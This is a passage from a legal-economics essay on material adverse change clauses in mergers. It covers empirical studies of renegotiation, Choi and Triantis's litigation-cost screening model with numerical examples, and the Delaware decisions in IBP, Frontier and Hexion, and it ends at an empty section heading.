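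Hwang (2022), in *Collaborative Intent*, looks for the explanation inside each company. She interviewed about two dozen in-house lawyers and businesspeople who had led negotiations for their employers, in industries ranging from energy to entertainment. She asked them all the same open-ended questions, concentrated on large and unusual deals, and found new interviewees through introductions from earlier ones. They all described having to build agreement among their own colleagues, combining the demands of finance, human resources and technical staff into a single position to take to the other side.

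Some vague terms came from getting a contract approved inside a company. One general counsel said that his company sometimes left a point vague because that was the only way to make everyone inside it comfortable. "The punt is the move," he said. In other cases, the staff who would do the work wanted more leeway. When a local government asked a car-dealership company to service its vehicles within three days, the company's lawyer added "subject to parts availability" and an exception for factors beyond the company's control. At a company that runs concert venues, the maintenance team got a duty to clean "immediately" changed to "as soon as practicable". Hwang concludes that gaps in a contract may be byproducts of getting it through a bureaucracy rather than a deliberate design.

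The interviews are weaker evidence about MAC clauses. Hwang opens her article with *Akorn* but quotes no interviewee on the clause. Some interviewees told her that senior executives control major acquisitions more tightly than other deals, which leaves less room for the internal bargaining she describes. Most of the concrete examples also involve a company loosening its own promises, whereas a vague MAC clause gives the seller no extra room to perform and may give the buyer a way out.

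### Price cuts outside court

In a sample of 755 deals, Denis and Macias found that material adverse events were the underlying cause of 69 percent of terminations and 80 percent of renegotiations. No Delaware court had yet found an MAE, so the researchers had identified these events themselves.

Macias (2009), in *Risk Allocation and Flexibility in Acquisitions*, also found that investors respond to the clause. After the parties announce a merger, the target's shares usually trade a little below the agreed price, because the deal might fail or the price might fall. This gap, the arbitrage spread, was wider in deals with fewer exceptions, where the buyer has more ways out. Buyers in those deals also offered higher premiums over the target's market price. This suggests that sellers accept a broader right to leave because buyers pay for it, which would help explain the puzzle about leverage.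 If bargaining power alone set the terms, premiums would be higher in deals with more exceptions, because a strong target could demand both.

This answer has two problems. First, if the parties fix the price before negotiating the exceptions, as Higbee and his coauthors report, the buyer must be paying for terms it expects to get later. Second, the comparison is between deals with more and fewer exceptions, not between vague and precise triggers. Almost every agreement leaves "material" undefined, so the data can't be used to estimate what the vagueness itself is worth.

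Macias found that when buyers renegotiated after an event specific to the target, they reduced the premium by an average of 15 percent. If "premium" has its usual meaning, the amount by which the offer exceeds the target's market value, the reduction is a much smaller share of the total price. For example, an offer of $130 million for a company with a market value of $100 million includes a $30 million premium. Cutting that premium by 15 percent saves the buyer $4.5 million, or about 3.5 percent of the price.

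Some reductions are much larger. In 2007, Lone Star agreed to buy the mortgage company Accredited Home Lenders for about $400 million, or $15.10 a share, but later claimed an MAE. Losing in court would have left Accredited without a buyer just after its auditors had warned that it might fail, while Lone Star could have had to pay the full price for a company in that condition. They settled at $11.75 a share, or $295 million in total, and Lone Star agreed to put another $49 million into the business as working capital. The new price was 22 percent below the original, although no judge had ruled that the change was material.

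The parties may also settle an MAE claim by replacing the purchase with a much smaller deal. Later in 2007, the private equity firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts and the bank Goldman Sachs tried to leave their $8 billion agreement to buy the audio equipment maker Harman International. Leaving without an excuse would have cost $225 million, so they cited lower earnings projections and claimed an MAE. They ended up buying $400 million of Harman's notes, convertible into shares, instead of the company. Davidoff argues that in such disputes the termination fee acts as a ceiling on the settlement. The seller knows that the buyer can always pay the fee and leave, and that an open fight over an MAE will hurt the business, so it has a strong reason to accept less.

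### Why court decisions are an unrepresentative sample

Disputes that settle leave no judicial opinion, so the cases that reach judgment are not a fair sample of the clause's influence. Parties generally settle unless their estimates of what a judgment would be worth differ by more than the cost of a trial.

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $400 million for a company that is now worth $250 million, putting $150 million at stake, and each side would spend $10 million on a trial. The seller thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, so it expects to gain $90 million from a trial, or $80 million after costs. The buyer puts the seller's chance at 50 percent, so it expects to lose $75 million, or $85 million with costs. Both would be better off agreeing on a new price between $330 million and $335 million. If the seller were 80 percent confident, it would expect to gain $110 million after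 costs. The buyer would pay at most $85 million to avoid a trial, so the case would go to court.

The clearest cases are the most likely to settle before a court rules. If the target's business has plainly collapsed, lawyers for both sides will probably make similar predictions about the ruling, and the seller will accept a lower price or let the buyer withdraw. Judges see more of the disputes in which one side is overconfident or the facts are hard to interpret. Buyers could therefore lose repeatedly in court even if many claims succeed outside it. During the pandemic, for example, the buyers of Tiffany and Taubman obtained lower prices without a ruling on whether an MAE had occurred.

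A price cut after a buyer invokes the clause doesn't show that the buyer's claim was valid. Thomas argues that buyers bring claims with no real chance of success after only a slight fall in the target's value. Researchers who count renegotiations will therefore include some bluffs. They will also miss every deal in which the clause worked without anyone invoking it, such as one in which the seller paid to keep its best scientists because it feared losing the sale.

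## How litigation costs can make a vague trigger work better than a precise one

Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of litigating a vague term like "material", which the explanations so far treat as a drawback, can be useful because the seller decides whether to pay it. When a buyer claims an MAE and refuses to close, the seller has to sue to get its price, and the seller knows better than anyone whether the business is damaged. If lawsuits are expensive, a seller with a damaged business and a poor case may not sue, and the buyer escapes a bad deal without a trial. A seller with a sound business has better odds, so it may find a lawsuit worth the cost.

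Economists call this screening, which means separating good claims from bad ones by an action that only people with good claims find worthwhile. Choi and Triantis had already applied the idea to contracts in *Completing Contracts in the Shadow of Costly Verification* (2008), where the cost of suing discourages a party from making weak claims that the other side broke its promise. In mergers, a judge who is expensive and often wrong can therefore produce better results than a numerical test that is free to apply and more often right.

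### An investment that prevents a loss

In their main example, a company is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller. Before closing, it may suffer a shock, such as the loss of valuable customers, that cuts these values to $50 million and $40 million. The seller can prevent the shock, which is otherwise certain, by spending $40 million on things a court can't easily check, such as customer relations and employee morale. The investment costs $40 million and saves the buyer $50 million of value, so the parties would like a contract that leads the seller to make it.

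Choi and Triantis assume that both sides can see whether the shock has happened. They also assume that the seller has all the bargaining power, both at signing and in any renegotiation, so it names a price that the buyer can only accept or refuse.

If the buyer has to close whatever happens, the seller gets the same price with or without the investment, so it won't invest. The buyer foresees this and will pay only $50 million. The deal goes ahead, but the parties lose the $10 million the investment would have added.

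A proxy such as reported earnings might help. Let the buyer leave if the proxy comes out low, and let the proxy be 75 percent accurate, so that it is low three times out of four after a shock and high three times out of four without one. A seller that invests will get the full price, because the buyer still wants a sound company even if the proxy happens to be low. A seller that doesn't invest has a 75 percent chance of a low result, after which it can get only $50 million. But it has a 25 percent chance of a high result, which forces the buyer to pay full price for a damaged company. With P as the contract price in millions of dollars, investing pays only if

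P − 40 ≥ 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × P

This requires a price of at least $103.33 million, but the company is never worth more than $100 million to the buyer. The proxy therefore fails, and the parties are back to a price of $50 million and no investment.

Now replace the proxy with a MAC clause and a judge who gets the answer right only 60 percent of the time. A trial costs each side $25 million, whoever wins. The price is $100 million, the seller has not invested, and the buyer claims an MAE. If the seller sued and won, it would receive $100 million for a company worth $40 million to it. Since it has only a 40 percent chance of winning, its expected gain in millions is

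0.4 × (100 − 40) − 25 = −1

A seller that has not invested would lose $1 million on average by suing, so it accepts a new price of $50 million. If it had invested, it would have received $100 million and kept $60 million after the cost of the investment. The seller therefore invests, the buyer is willing to pay $100 million, and nobody goes to court.

| Contract, at a price of $100 million | Seller keeps if it invests | Seller keeps if it doesn't | Does it invest? |
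|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer must close | $60 million | $100 million | No |
| Buyer may leave if the proxy is low | $60 million | $62.5 million | No |
| Buyer may leave if there is an MAE | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |

The 75 percent accurate proxy fails by a small margin, since an 80 percent accurate one would have been just good enough. With these valuations, the MAC clause gives the seller a reason to make any investment that costs up to $50 million, which covers every investment worth making. The 75 percent proxy does so only up to $37.5 million. A vague term therefore has the advantage when prevention is worthwhile but expensive.

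Vagueness matters here only because it makes enforcement costly. Choi and Triantis note that a precise term would have the same effect if the facts were expensive enough to prove. But charging the seller a fee to enforce the earnings test would not work, because the seller would already know the result. If earnings were high after a shock, it would willingly pay $25 million to collect a certain $60 million. For the cost to work, the seller must pay before it learns the outcome, and its private knowledge of the business must affect its chances of winning. Because these contracts depend on costly enforcement, a reform that made judges more accurate could make them work less well if it also made trials much cheaper.

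### Protecting a seller that did invest

So far the cost of a trial has only stopped a bad lawsuit, but in this example it would also stop a seller that invested from bringing a good one. If the buyer refused to close, the seller would still own a company worth $80 million to it, so it would gain only $20 million by winning. A 60 percent chance of $20 million is worth $12 million, less than half the cost of the trial. Choi and Triantis acknowledge this problem in a footnote. It doesn't matter in their example because the company is worth the full price to the buyer, and a buyer with no bargaining power gains nothing by threatening to leave.

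But on these assumptions a contract that let the buyer leave for any reason would work just as well. The seller would get $100 million for a sound company and $50 million for a damaged one, so it would invest, and the parties would need neither a MAC clause nor a judge. Real buyers, however, have some bargaining power. If they knew the seller couldn't afford to sue, they could demand a discount even on a sound company.

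A reverse termination fee can solve this problem. If the buyer owes $60 million for leaving without an MAE, the seller has $60 million at stake whether or not its company is damaged. The seller of a sound company expects to win $36 million (0.6 × $60 million), while the seller of a damaged one expects $24 million (0.4 × $60 million). If a trial costs $25 million, only the seller of the sound company will sue. The prospect of that lawsuit deters the buyer from bluffing.

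### The range of costs that works

With $60 million at stake, a trial that costs the seller between $24 million and $36 million deters bad claims but not good ones. Below that range every seller sues, and above it none does. In general, the cost as a share of the stake must be higher than a bad claim's chance of success and lower than a good claim's. Such a range exists only if good claims win more often than bad ones, and it widens as the judge becomes more accurate.

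The parties can adjust the stake by changing the reverse fee, which needs to be larger when a trial is more expensive. If a trial cost $10 million instead of $25 million, a fee of $20 million would again deter bad claims but not good ones, because a good claim would be worth $12 million and a bad one $8 million.

The parties can also change who pays for the trial. Choi and Triantis consider a rule that the loser pays both sides' costs. With $60 million at stake and costs of $21 million a side, a seller with a bad case has a 40 percent chance of winning $60 million and a 60 percent chance of paying $42 million. It won't sue, because it would expect to lose $1.2 million. If each side paid its own costs, it would expect to gain $3 million. The rule widens the range of costs per side at which only a seller with a good case sues, from $24–36 million to $20–45 million, because it raises the expected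 cost of bringing a bad case and lowers that of a good one.

Courts usually put the burden of proof on the buyer, but a contract could make the seller prove that no MAE occurred, or require "clear and convincing" evidence instead of a preponderance. Choi and Triantis suggest this as a way to raise the cost of suing when it is too low. It would presumably also reduce the seller's chance of winning, whether its case was good or bad, and so lower both ends of the range.

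Arbitration might reduce litigation costs when they are too high. Arbitration is common in purchases of private companies but much less common in purchases of public ones, and Choi and Triantis doubt that arbitrators would be much more competent than Delaware's judges. Limiting discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony before trial, would save managers' time as well as legal fees.

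### Costs and court decisions in real mergers

Fairly small changes to the main example make the screen fail. Suppose a trial costs each side $20 million instead of $25 million. After a shock, the seller's expected gain from suing is 0.4 × $60 million − $20 million, or $4 million, so it sues. The buyer faces $20 million in costs and a 40 percent chance of paying $100 million for a company worth $50 million, so it expects to lose $40 million at trial and would pay up to $90 million for the company to avoid one. A seller that can get $90 million without investing won't invest to keep $60 million, and its incentive to invest is weaker than under the proxy. Reducing the contract price to $90 million would make a bad lawsuit unprofitable, but the seller would then gain nothing by investing.

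The judge's mistakes can have the same effect. If sellers won 90 percent of the time even after a real shock, the seller of a damaged company would expect to gain $29 million by suing (0.9 × $60 million − $25 million). The table shows how the range changes with the judge's accuracy. It includes a stake of $900 million, the size of the reverse fee in the Sallie Mae deal.

| Chance that a bad claim wins | Chance that a good claim wins | Range of costs, $60 million at stake | Range of costs, $900 million at stake |
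|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | $24–36 million | $360–540 million |
| 20% | 80% | $12–48 million | $180–720 million |
| 90% | 99% | $54–59.4 million | $810–891 million |

Delaware judges have rarely found an MAE, which suggests that the bottom row may be the most realistic. In that row, a lawsuit deters nobody unless it costs at least 90 percent of what the seller could win. But the number of seller victories alone doesn't establish that the bottom row is realistic. Sellers would also win most trials if the screen worked perfectly, because those with bad cases would never sue and judges would see only sound companies.

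The legal test is better evidence. Thomas points out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a buyer has to show that poor performance will last for years, usually from only a few months of results. A seller whose earnings have fallen sharply can therefore be fairly confident of winning, even if the fall later proves permanent. Perhaps the parties know this and want the clause to cover only catastrophes. Judges would then make few mistakes by the parties' own standard, but the clause would give a seller little reason to prevent the smaller losses in the investment example.

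Choi and Triantis accept that readers may also doubt whether litigation costs often fall in the right range. They reply that the seller's stake is only the difference between the price of the company and what it is worth if the seller keeps it, which is much less than the full price. They also count indirect costs, such as distracted managers and a damaged reputation.

Even so, the required costs are large. If a judge is right 60 percent of the time, a lawsuit would have to cost Sallie Mae at least $360 million to screen claims over a $900 million fee. Legal fees alone would be unlikely to reach that amount, so most of the cost would have to be harm to the business. But the buyer's public accusation does much of that harm whether or not the seller sues, and only the additional harm from going to court can affect the decision to sue. The $100 million fee in the United Rentals deal would have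 required a cost of $40 million to $60 million, which is more plausible. Most large agreements let the seller ask instead for an order to complete the purchase. The whole difference between the agreed price and the company's current value is then at stake, and the required cost rises with it.

Thomas's doubts about predicting legal costs suggest that the parties would struggle to aim for the right range when they sign. The cost depends on the judge, the number of documents and expert witnesses, each side's strategy and whether anyone appeals, and the parties know almost none of this when they draft the contract. Thomas treats future legal costs as uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk because it can't be measured. Lawyers who write contracts also tend to have little trial experience, and he cites interviews at large law firms in which researchers found few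 signs that they talk to colleagues who have it. In the main example, the highest cost that works is only one and a half times the lowest, so a moderate error in predicting costs would miss the range.

The seller also has to judge its own chances accurately. Thomas cites a study in which lawyers were often too optimistic when they predicted the results of their own cases. If a seller with a 40 percent chance of winning $60 million believed it had a 50 percent chance, it would sue, because it would expect to gain $5 million after paying $25 million for the trial.

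Choi and Triantis claim only that a vague clause can work better than a precise one, and they don't compare it with other solutions to the same problems. They also call it unrealistic to assume that the seller's investment completely determines whether the shock happens. In practice a careful seller can still lose its best customers.

### Signaling a sound company at signing

A MAC clause may also help a seller prove before signing that its company is sound. Choi and Triantis consider sellers that already know whether their accounts contain irregularities. In their example, a sound company is worth $100 million to the buyer and $70 million to its seller, while a troubled one is worth $60 million to the buyer and $50 million to its seller. The buyer learns which kind it is buying only shortly before closing.

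If sellers could signal only through the price, the owner of a troubled company would be tempted to ask for $100 million too. To prevent this, the buyer has to refuse four out of five offers at that price. A dishonest seller then has a one in five chance of getting $100 million and otherwise keeps a company worth $50 million. That averages $60 million, which is no more than it would get by being honest. But each refusal of a sound company loses the $30 million the sale would have created, so the expected loss is $24 million per sound company.

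If the buyer can leave when a 75 percent accurate proxy comes out low, dishonesty is less attractive to the seller, so the buyer needs to refuse only one $100 million offer in five and the expected loss falls to $6 million. With a MAC clause, a 60 percent accurate judge and a $25 million trial, the expected loss falls to zero. If the company is troubled, the buyer will find out before closing and claim an MAE. Suing would give the seller a 40 percent chance of gaining $50 million. That chance is worth $20 million, less than the cost of the trial, so the seller wouldn't sue. Since a seller can't profit by pretending that a troubled company is sound, the buyer can accept every offer at $100 million.

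Some evidence supports the signaling idea, that owners of sound companies offer easy exits because they don't think buyers will need them. Macias and Moeller (2016), in *Target signaling with material adverse change clauses in merger agreements*, studied deals that gave buyers broader rights to leave over problems specific to the target. On announcement of these deals, the target's shares rose more and the two companies' combined gains were larger. The targets were later less likely to suffer a MAC, although the deal was less likely to close if one occurred. The broader rights were more common where the target was of higher quality and outsiders knew less about it.

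The study is about how many events let the buyer leave, not how precisely the agreement describes them. In Choi and Triantis's example, a numerical trigger is also a useful signal, but a weaker one. To find out whether vagueness adds anything, researchers would need to compare deals with and without numerical triggers, and very few deals have them.

### Renegotiating when only the seller knows the damage

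In the remaining use, the parties learn after signing that something has gone wrong, but only the seller knows whether it has harmed the company. Choi and Triantis put the chance of harm at 75 percent. If the company is unharmed, it is worth $100 million to the buyer and $60 million to the seller, so the sale should go ahead. If it is harmed, it is worth nothing to the buyer and $50 million to the seller, so the seller should keep it. The contract price is $84 million, the judge is again right 60 percent of the time, and a trial costs each side $15 million.

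The buyer can't tell whether the company is sound or damaged, so it always claims an MAE. The seller of a damaged company lets the buyer go, because taking the case to judgment would leave it with $48.6 million on average, less than the $50 million it has by doing nothing. The seller of a sound company sues, and before the judgment it offers to settle for $90.4 million, the most the buyer would pay at that point. The buyer can accept only about 5 percent of these offers. If it accepted more, sellers of damaged companies would also sue in the hope of a settlement.

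Most of these lawsuits therefore continue to judgment, and the judge wrongly releases the buyer in 40 percent of them. Compared with perfect sorting, the expected loss in millions is

0.25 × (30 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 40) = 11.3

The 30 is what the two sides spend on the trial, and the 40 is the value lost when a good sale fails. A 75 percent accurate proxy has no trial costs but makes mistakes in both directions. It blocks a quarter of the good sales and forces through a quarter of the bad ones, which destroy $50 million each:

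0.25 × 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 0.25 × 50 = 11.88

The vague clause is better by about $0.6 million. Choi and Triantis warn that this advantage depends on trials not costing too much and on bad purchases being the main danger. With the price held at $84 million, the sorting works only if a trial costs each side between about $13.6 million and $15.6 million.

A more basic problem with this example is that the two companies would lose less by signing neither contract. The sale creates $40 million when the company is sound, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise. Without a contract, the companies would give up 0.25 × $40 million, or $10 million on average, which is less than either contract loses. The buyer would expect to lose about $1.4 million under the vague contract and should refuse to sign it. Making harm less likely wouldn't help, because selling a sound company creates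 $40 million, but when the company is sound the parties lose an average of $45.2 million to trial expenses and judicial mistakes.

Choi and Triantis suggest improving the contract by requiring the seller to prove that no MAE had occurred. The seller would then spend money before the buyer did, and the parties could settle at that point. They estimate that this would cut the expected loss to $6.3 million, which would make the contract worth signing. But their figure leaves out the buyer's trial costs, and the buyer would still have to refuse most settlement offers to deter the owners of damaged companies from suing. The argument about renegotiation is therefore weaker than the arguments about investment and signaling.

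### Replies and later research

Critics who see the clause as a bargaining tool for buyers, including Thomas and Zhou, agree that long lawsuits discourage sellers. But Thomas writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that sellers often settle even when they would probably win, so the wrong sellers give in. In the model's terms, these sellers face costs above the top of the range, so the strength of their claim makes no difference.

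Litigation costs can be too high for screening in some disputes and too low in others. A struggling mortgage lender may not survive a year in court, so it has to settle whatever the merits of its case. A stable company with several hundred million dollars at stake can sue even when its case is poor. Screening works only between these extremes, where costs discourage the owner of a damaged company from going to court but not the owner of a sound one.

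A 2023 Delaware ruling gives some evidence about the stakes in merger litigation. Before it, many merger agreements let a target claim the premium its shareholders lost if the buyer wrongly refused to close. In *Crispo v. Musk*, a Delaware judge held that targets could not enforce such terms, which reduced what they could win in damages. *Contractual Remedies in Mergers* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) examined 49 deals that were pending at the time, 35 of them under Delaware law. The ruling lowered the share prices of the Delaware targets relative to the other targets, and reduced the combined value of the Delaware buyers and targets.

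Lawyers responded quickly to the ruling. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 232 agreements from the year before it and the year after, and found that terms designed to restore the lost claim became far more common, appearing in about half of the later agreements. Delaware's legislature then changed the law to allow the original kind of term from August 2024. So parties do adjust the stakes of a lawsuit by contract, as Choi and Triantis had suggested. But these lawyers were trying to stop buyers from breaking their promises, and the study contains no evidence that they also wanted to discourage weak claims by sellers.

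The fall in combined value is also evidence against the screening theory. If the stakes in large mergers are usually too high for litigation costs to screen out bad claims, a ruling that lowered the stakes should have brought some deals closer to the range where screening works and made them more valuable. The evidence is weak, because the ruling applied to every kind of breach and targets could still ask a court to order the buyer to close. But it suggests that investors cared more about keeping buyers to their promises than about screening out bad claims.

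*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a use for vagueness that doesn't depend on the cost of a trial. An employer deliberately leaves the performance thresholds for a bonus imprecise, and the worker's uncertainty about exactly which results will earn which payment provides the incentive. The theory fits a merger less easily because it has one party design the contract for the other, whereas the buyer and seller of a large company negotiate the MAC clause together.

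## How Delaware courts gave the clause a narrow meaning

The value of a lawsuit over a MAC clause depends on what a judge will count as "material". The Delaware Court of Chancery worked out a test in three cases between 2001 and 2008, and the party claiming a material adverse effect lost all three.

### IBP v. Tyson

Strine (2001) had to decide in *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* whether Tyson Foods, the leading American chicken distributor, could abandon its purchase of IBP, the leading beef distributor. While bidding for IBP in an auction, Tyson learned that accounting fraud at a small IBP subsidiary had cost more than $30 million, and that IBP would fall well short of its earnings forecast. Tyson still raised its offer by $4 and won at $30 a share. The companies signed on January 1, 2001.

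A severe winter followed. Ranchers held underweight animals back from market, livestock prices rose, and IBP's margins shrank. Tyson was doing badly too. In March its founder and controlling shareholder, Don Tyson, decided to abandon the deal, and the company ended the agreement and sued IBP for fraud. It did not mention an MAE among its public reasons for leaving and raised that argument only later.

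IBP's first-quarter operating earnings, excluding unusual items, were 64 percent lower than a year before. The agreement's definition of an MAE had no exceptions, even for bad weather or a weak economy. IBP argued that its published warnings about swings in livestock supply amounted to an exception, but Strine replied that IBP should have bargained for one. The winter's effect could therefore count as an MAE if it was material.

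The definition didn't say how long an effect had to last. Strine reasoned that one bad quarter could matter a lot to a short-term speculator but much less to a company buying another as part of a long-term strategy. Such a buyer cares about earning power over a period that Strine thought should be "measured in years rather than months".

New York law governed the contract, and earlier New York cases gave little guidance. In one, a buyer had to complete its purchase of a fifth of the investment bank Bear Stearns even though the bank had lost $100 million in the 1987 stock market crash. In another, a three-month fall in bookings at the airline Pan Am was a material adverse change, but Pan Am was already in serious trouble and the other party was financing its rescue.

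Strine therefore treated the case as a policy question about who should bear the uncertainty, and he put it on the buyer. Merger agreements already deal with many specific risks in detail, so he read the general clause as a "backstop" against unknown events that substantially threaten the target's overall earning power for a long time. Lawyers call the duration requirement "durational significance". He also feared that a looser reading would push lawyers into writing extremely detailed clauses with many exceptions, which Denis's counts of exceptions show they did anyway.

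At its first-quarter rate, IBP would have earned about $200 million in 2001, compared with a five-year average of about $386 million. Strine accepted that such a year would matter to a reasonable buyer but was not persuaded that the trouble would last. Results had improved once ranchers began selling the animals they had held back. Analysts expected IBP to earn between $1.50 and $1.74 a share in 2001 and at least $2.33 in 2002. IBP had averaged $1.85 a share from 1996 to 1998, so the forecasts were in line with earlier low points in the cattle cycle. Tyson's own investment bank still considered $30 a fair price, and Tyson offered no expert evidence of how much value IBP had lost. Strine found no MAE, though he called himself "confessedly torn".

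He then ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. Damages would have been enormous and hard to calculate, partly because IBP's shareholders could take Tyson stock and share in the combined company's gains. Tyson also admitted that the merger still made strategic sense, and as the owner it could replace any IBP managers it couldn't work with.

Strine wrote that IBP could not have disproved a material adverse effect by "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard Delaware requires before a judge orders a party to perform. But he left open whether Delaware would apply that standard to this question or only to the choice of remedy, and IBP could have sought damages under the ordinary standard. The law firm Katten therefore went too far in concluding that Tyson would have won under Delaware law.

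### Frontier v. Holly

Frontier Oil v. Holly, a case between two oil refiners, brought this reading into Delaware law. On March 30, 2003, Frontier agreed to acquire Holly for cash and Frontier stock. Three days earlier, Holly's management had learned that the activist Erin Brockovich and a Los Angeles law firm were preparing a lawsuit that blamed oil wells next to Beverly Hills High School for cancers among former students. A Frontier subsidiary had owned an interest in the wells until 1995. Holly had recently settled a lawsuit whose plaintiff claimed more than $1 billion in damages, and it wanted to know how serious the new threat was.

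Frontier's chief financial officer called the claim a "bunch of hooey", and Frontier assured Holly that only the subsidiary could be liable. Before signing, Holly negotiated a promise from Frontier that the threatened lawsuit would not have, or reasonably be expected to have, an MAE on Frontier. The parties also added the word "prospects" to the definition of an MAE. In June the first plaintiffs sued Frontier itself, and Holly's lawyers then found documents in which Frontier had guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations. Holly tried to renegotiate, but Frontier said Holly had broken the agreement and sued it.

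Noble (2005), in *Frontier Oil Corporation v. Holly Corporation*, remarked that defining a "Material Adverse Effect" as a "material adverse effect" was not especially helpful. He saw no reason for Delaware to differ from the reading in *IBP*. Holly argued that it needed to show only that a threatened lawsuit existed, and that Frontier would then have to prove it harmless. Noble put the burden of proof on Holly. He pointed out that the parties had negotiated after *IBP* and could have assigned the burden in the contract.

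Frontier argued that a threatened lawsuit can never be an MAE because its outcome is too speculative. Noble rejected this rule because some lawsuits are predictable and serious enough to qualify. He also agreed with Holly that this lawsuit could be catastrophic, with judgments in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But Holly barely tried to show how likely that was. It offered no scientific evidence linking the wells to the cancers, and Noble suspected that an oil company might not want to argue that petroleum causes cancer. Holly suggested that any jury trial carries a 10 percent chance of losing, which Noble dismissed as speculation. Holly's expert first said that liability could exceed $100 million, but he conceded that he wouldn't tell a client to expect that.

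The remaining issue was the cost of defending the lawsuit, which Frontier's expert estimated at $11 million to $13 million and Holly's at $40 million to $50 million. Noble put the cost at $15 million to $20 million, roughly 5 percent of Frontier's value of about $338 million, and concluded that Frontier could absorb it over time. Holly received $1 because Frontier had been wrong to declare the agreement broken, and Frontier received nothing.

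### Hexion v. Huntsman

The third case came out of the credit crisis. In July 2007 Hexion, a chemical company controlled by the private equity firm Apollo, agreed to buy another chemical company, Huntsman, for $10.6 billion, including debt. To beat a rival bidder, Hexion accepted unusually strict terms. Hexion could not back out if its financing failed, and the $325 million limit on its damages would not apply if it knowingly and intentionally broke its promises.

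Huntsman then had several disappointing quarters. After the results for early 2008, one of Apollo's models showed a return on the deal of 11 to 18 percent, compared with the 27 to 32 percent Apollo had told its investors to expect. Apollo met its lawyers in May to discuss whether Huntsman had suffered an MAE. It then turned to the argument that the combined company would be insolvent, and hired a valuation firm to support it. In June Hexion sued on both grounds.

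In *Hexion Specialty Chemicals, Inc. v. Huntsman Corp.* (2008), Hexion's expert compared Huntsman with other chemical companies and placed it in the bottom tenth on most measures. Vice Chancellor Lamb of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that this comparison mattered only if Huntsman had first suffered a material adverse effect (MAE). The disproportionate-effect rule limits the clause's exceptions, so doing worse than the rest of the industry is not in itself an MAE.

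Lamb then chose to measure earnings by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) rather than earnings per share. Earnings per share depend partly on how much a company has borrowed, and a buyer paying cash will replace the target's debt and shares with its own financing. He compared each period with the same period a year earlier. Huntsman's EBITDA for 2007 was 3 percent below that for 2006, and its managers projected a further fall of 7 percent in 2008. Hexion projected a fall of 11 percent that year.

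The decline looked worse against Huntsman's forecasts. When the parties signed, its managers were projecting EBITDA of $1.289 billion for 2008. A year later they expected $879 million, 32 percent less. But Huntsman had expressly declined in the agreement to guarantee its forecasts, and Lamb reasoned that treating a missed forecast as an MAE would give Hexion a guarantee it had not obtained. Apollo had never fully believed the forecasts. In two of the four models it built before the signing, Huntsman's projected 2009 earnings were lower than what analysts were predicting by the time of the trial.

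Hexion also pointed to two struggling divisions, which made pigments and textile chemicals. But the definition covered the company "taken as a whole", and Huntsman had expected the two divisions to produce only a quarter of its EBITDA. Huntsman's debt had also grown by 5 or 6 percent, although its managers had expected it to shrink by more than $1 billion. Lamb gave this little weight because Apollo's models had assumed no such reduction.

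Hexion's last argument concerned the burden of proof. A party suing on a contract normally must prove that the conditions for performance are met, and the absence of an MAE was one of these conditions. Lamb answered that most conditions are easily checked facts, but MAE clauses are "strange animals". He held that, whatever form the clause takes, the party trying to escape the contract must prove that an MAE occurred unless the contract clearly says otherwise.

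Lamb found that Hexion had knowingly and intentionally broken its promises, so the $325 million limit did not apply. He ordered Hexion to do everything the agreement required except close the deal.

### The resulting test

Together, the three decisions give a judge five questions to ask.

1. How large is the harm? It must substantially threaten the earning power of the whole company.
2. How long will it last? Poor results must be likely to continue for years.
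3. Would it matter to a reasonable long-term buyer? Judges assume that the buyer is one unless there is evidence that it isn't.
4. Is the cause specific to the company? This requirement comes from the exceptions in the contract. IBP's agreement had none, so even a hard winter could count. With the usual exceptions, harm from an industry-wide cause counts only if it is disproportionate.
5. Has the party that wants to leave proved that an MAE occurred?

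*IBP* also refers to "unknown events", but that phrase fits *Frontier* badly because both sides knew about the threatened lawsuit when they signed. Adams (2023), in *The Word Material Is Ambiguous in Contracts*, notes that in 2021 a Delaware judge suggested "unspecified risks and events" as a more precise phrase. Adams also found that Delaware judges were still asking for a strong showing that year.

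### Why judges so rarely found an MAE

By 2008 commentators had noticed that no Delaware court had ever found an MAE in a merger, and Lamb wrote that this was "not a coincidence". A buyer usually has only a few months of bad results with which to prove that the harm will last for years. But the three claims failed for different reasons. Strine acknowledged that he might have decided for Tyson if he had taken a shorter-term view. In *Frontier* the burden of proof was decisive, because neither side could say how the Beverly Hills lawsuit would end. Hexion's claim was weak under almost any test, because a fall in annual earnings of 3 percent and then 7 percent is small.

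Judges also suspected some buyers of simply regretting the price. Strine wrote that Tyson had "buyer's regret". Tyson did not mention an MAE when it left the deal, and he took this as a sign that it hadn't understood a short-term fall to be one. Lamb thought Apollo had followed a "carefully designed plan" to obtain an insolvency opinion that would frighten off its lenders. In *Level 4 Yoga, LLC v. CorePower Yoga, LLC* (2022), the judge described a buyer that turned to its contract "looking for ammunition" when the seller would not delay closing. Regret doesn't settle whether an MAE occurred, since a buyer that overpaid may also have a target that has collapsed. Good faith doesn't save a weak case either, and Holly lost even though Noble found that it had honestly tried to rescue its merger.

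The decided cases also make MAE claims look weaker than they are, because parties tend to settle the strongest ones before a judge rules.

### Whether the cases made "material" precise

As judges applied the clause, some parts of it became precise enough for lawyers to look up the answer. After *Hexion*, a lawyer knew who had to prove an MAE, which earnings figure to use in a cash deal and which periods to compare. But no judge had said how far earnings had to fall to count as an MAE.

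The cases don't set a percentage threshold either. In *IBP*, a 64 percent fall in earnings in one quarter was not enough, but Strine cited a 1990 opinion in which another Delaware judge thought a 50 percent fall over two consecutive quarters probably would be. The two are compatible if the length of the decline matters enough, but then no single percentage can settle the question. As long as buyers kept losing, new cases could only show which declines were not enough.

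The test also replaces "material" with several other vague words, such as "substantially", "reasonable" and "durationally-significant". Adams argues that any explanation of "material" will be vague, and he compares the court decisions on the word to "scattered pieces of a puzzle".

In 2009 lawyers could have warned a buyer that it would probably lose if it invoked the clause, but they couldn't have said what fall in earnings would release it from the deal. The warning was useful for ordinary disappointments but less useful for a real collapse, and no Delaware judge found a collapse serious enough to release a buyer until *Akorn* in 2018.

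### Is the test too narrow?

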